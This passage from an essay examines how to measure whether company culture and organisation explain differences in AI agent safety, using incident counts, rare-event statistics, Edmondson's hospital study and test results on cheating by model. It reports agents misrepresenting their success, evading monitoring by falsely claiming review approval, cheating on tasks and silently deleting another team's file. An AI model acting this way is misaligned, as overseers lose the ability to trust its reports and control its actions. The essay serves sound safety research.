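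The totals also depend on how incidents are counted. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses what AI News calls a broader automated pipeline, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database had for all of 2025. Some entries have little to do with how developers run their companies. One, listed on the AI Incident Database's page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more relevant, with 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, but it too counts incidents without measuring how much the systems were used.

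For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved its work. The team found these cases without relying on employees to report them. If agents misbehaved in 2% of sessions at one company and 1% at another, roughly 2,400 sessions from each would probably be enough to detect the difference.

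### How long rare events take

Serious incidents are much rarer than that. Suppose a company runs *n* independent trials of an agent and has no serious incidents. If the true chance of an incident in each trial is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would be unlikely to produce this record, but any lower rate is still possible.

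After 1,000 trials without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the company's agents do a million tasks a month, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents a month. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without an incident.

Comparing two companies is also slow. If one has four serious incidents a year and the other, with the same amount of use, has two, the first has two-thirds of their combined incidents, whereas equally safe companies would each have about half. Researchers would need about 68 incidents to tell two-thirds from a half with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference ("80% power") and no more than a 5% chance of finding a false one. At six incidents a year between the two companies, that would take about 11 years, roughly as long as OpenAI has existed.

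If near misses are 50 times as common, the companies have 300 a year between them, and the same comparison takes about 12 weeks. The figure of 50 is a guess. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents and classes 121 as severe, which leaves about 29 milder ones for each severe one. At that ratio, the comparison would take 20 weeks. The true ratio is probably higher, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance.

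Clustering is a bigger problem, because the calculation treats every near miss as a separate event, but one badly isolated test can produce many. Around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages in the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, and it's unclear whether that counts as one near miss or 1,200. If near misses came in batches of five, 12 weeks would become more than a year. Near misses are also useful only if they rise and fall with serious incidents. Blocked deletions might predict accidental deletions but not agents escaping from a test.

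Researchers can't simply wait longer either. Beus and colleagues found that the link between safety climate and later injuries weakened as the period for counting injuries lengthened. They had suggested beforehand that this could happen because the technology, the managers or the climate itself would change in the meantime. At an AI company, all three may change within a year.

### Why open teams can look worse

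Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators checked patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. The rate tended to be higher where staff thought better of their nurse manager's coaching, with a correlation of 0.74, and differences in how ill the patients were did not explain this. Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, had expected well-led units to make fewer errors.

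Edmondson concluded that staff under good managers were more willing to admit mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

The best evidence for Edmondson's explanation is in a note in her paper. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also showed up in patients' charts, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. Eight units are too few to be sure that the two correlations really differ, and neither shows that the open units were safer. Edmondson wrote that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected.

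A regulator who ranked AI developers by the near misses their staff report could therefore end up punishing the most open one. The count should instead come from software logs, or from sessions that outsiders collect, as Zhang's team did. Logs only partly solve the problem, because a careful company also monitors more and so may log more near misses. OpenAI's reasoning monitor, for example, was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. For a fair comparison, companies would have to run the same monitor, with the same alarm threshold, on the same share of their traffic.

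Edmondson told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that the effect was "very much a local phenomenon", typical of groups of four to 20 people and not of whole organisations. If AI companies are similar, a company-wide average will hide most of the variation. Comparing teams within one company would show more of it and remove some confounders, since the teams share the company's money and often its models.

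### A trial run with Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that allows a rough first comparison of companies. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The table gives some of the results.

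| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The result is clearly related to the developer, since the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. But two of Google's models differ by 55 percentage points, more than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. If a company's culture largely determined how its models behave, models from the same company should be more alike.

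Gemini 3.8 Flash is an older model, and Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster ones, so age or size might explain its score. Age can't explain the gap between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan dates them six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Google's culture did not change in six days. Something narrower must account for the gap, such as size, training or chance. (Chance is a real possibility, because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.)

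Gray Swan's results are evidence against a uniform company culture that shapes every model, but not against the influence of teams or budgets. Google's managers may have given one model more safety training than the other. If so, the cause is a decision about resources, which organisational design is supposed to govern. Different teams may also have trained the two models, and Edmondson would expect teams to differ. To find out, researchers would need to know how much staff time and computing power went into each model's safety training, and to compare models of similar size and date.

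The ranking of companies also changes from test to test. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran five models on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's three models tried in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%, so Anthropic did better. Those were older models on different tasks, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The institute thought cheating depended largely on the particular training techniques. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures whether instructions hidden in documents can hijack an agent.

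Instructions can matter as much as the choice of developer. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models hacking tasks with and without warnings against cheating. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it made four models cheat more. This drop is larger than the gap between the best models from OpenAI and Google in Gray Swan's test. The detection method also affects the results. NIST warned that its cheating figures showed what its current tool had detected and were not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

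Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some commercial interest in staying on good terms with them. The larger limitation here is that its public tests examine models and not the people around them. At a company with a good monitor and alert staff, somebody might have stopped the agent before it deleted the other team's file.

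### Four designs

Even perfect measurements of existing companies would leave many rival explanations for any difference. Study designs can remove some of them.

| Design | Confounder it removes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with a comparison group | Trends that affect everyone, such as better models | Very few companies are similar enough |
| Staggered introduction across teams, in random order | Keener teams going first | Staff and habits spread between teams |
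| Planted faults | Differences in how many faults occur and how many staff report | Staff learn to recognise the drills |
| Pooled confidential data | Differences in what companies choose to publish | Fear of competitors, regulators and courts |

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts would suit a before-and-after study. Suppose the company's typical response time fell from ten hours to four, while that of a competitor without such a rule fell from nine hours to six over the same months. Only three of the six hours OpenAI saved would then be attributed to the rule. Even that might be too many, because OpenAI adopted the rule after an embarrassing failure, when staff would probably have responded faster anyway.

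A company could test the claim by staggering a change across its teams in random order, much as Norwegian researchers did with surgical checklists. The change could be to give every serious alert a named owner with the power to pause the agents. If this raised the share of alerts that staff act on within an hour from 50% to 70%, detecting the effect would require about 100 alerts in each group, assuming the alerts were unrelated. But colleagues tend to handle alerts in similar ways. With ten alerts per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them (an invented figure), each group would need nearly 200 alerts, or about 20 teams. A frontier developer could manage this if it did not reorganise the teams during the test.

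Researchers who plant faults know exactly how many there were. An internal auditor might insert a fabricated record of an agent copying customers' files to an outside server, then time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the agent. Companies already test monitoring software in a similar way. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a pilot assessment by METR, gives a catch rate of over 80% in artificial scenarios. Testing how staff respond is the obvious next step. About 20 planted faults at each company would be enough to distinguish a response rate of 95% from one of 50%. Distinguishing 90% from 85% would take about 700 at each, and no company could run that many without staff noticing. If drills are frequent, staff may also mistake a real alarm for another drill.

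Pooling data would help with the shortage of companies. Detecting a correlation of −0.3 between safety climate and incidents takes about 85 organisations, and −0.2 takes nearly 200. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, but thousands of businesses use their models. If 200 of them ran the same agent and sent their logs and staff surveys to a trusted third party, the model would be the same for all of them, as in the invented example. The surveys would have to come before the incidents, since accidents also change how staff see their employer. It would be difficult to get businesses to take part, because a court might order the third party to hand over the records. Still, developers have cooperated with outsiders before. URIBurner lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in METR's pilot.

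The best first test would probably take place within a single company, which would plant faults in every team's work and randomly choose which teams change first. The company would not need a competitor's consent, its teams would share the same technology, and the fault count would not depend on what staff chose to report.

### What would count against the claim

If nearly every team passed on planted faults promptly, whatever its habits and reporting lines, organisation would have little effect on whether safeguards work.

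The claim that culture and design explain differences in safety between companies would fail if there were no such differences. Suppose 100 businesses run the same agent, each with enough use to expect ten near misses a month. If their counts differed only by chance, about 96 of them would record between four and 16 in a given month. If the real counts were no more spread out than that, there would be no differences for culture to explain, and researchers would know this without measuring culture. A wider spread would not prove that culture was the cause, since some businesses also give their agents riskier work.

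A trial would most damage the case for reform if staff reported a better safety climate and answered alerts faster, but the agents carried out as many harmful actions as before. The trial would have to be large, because a small one could easily miss a real benefit. If it recorded about 700 independent harmful actions in each group and found no difference, it would rule out a reduction of more than about 10%. A company with that result would have good reason to spend on better monitors instead of on reform.
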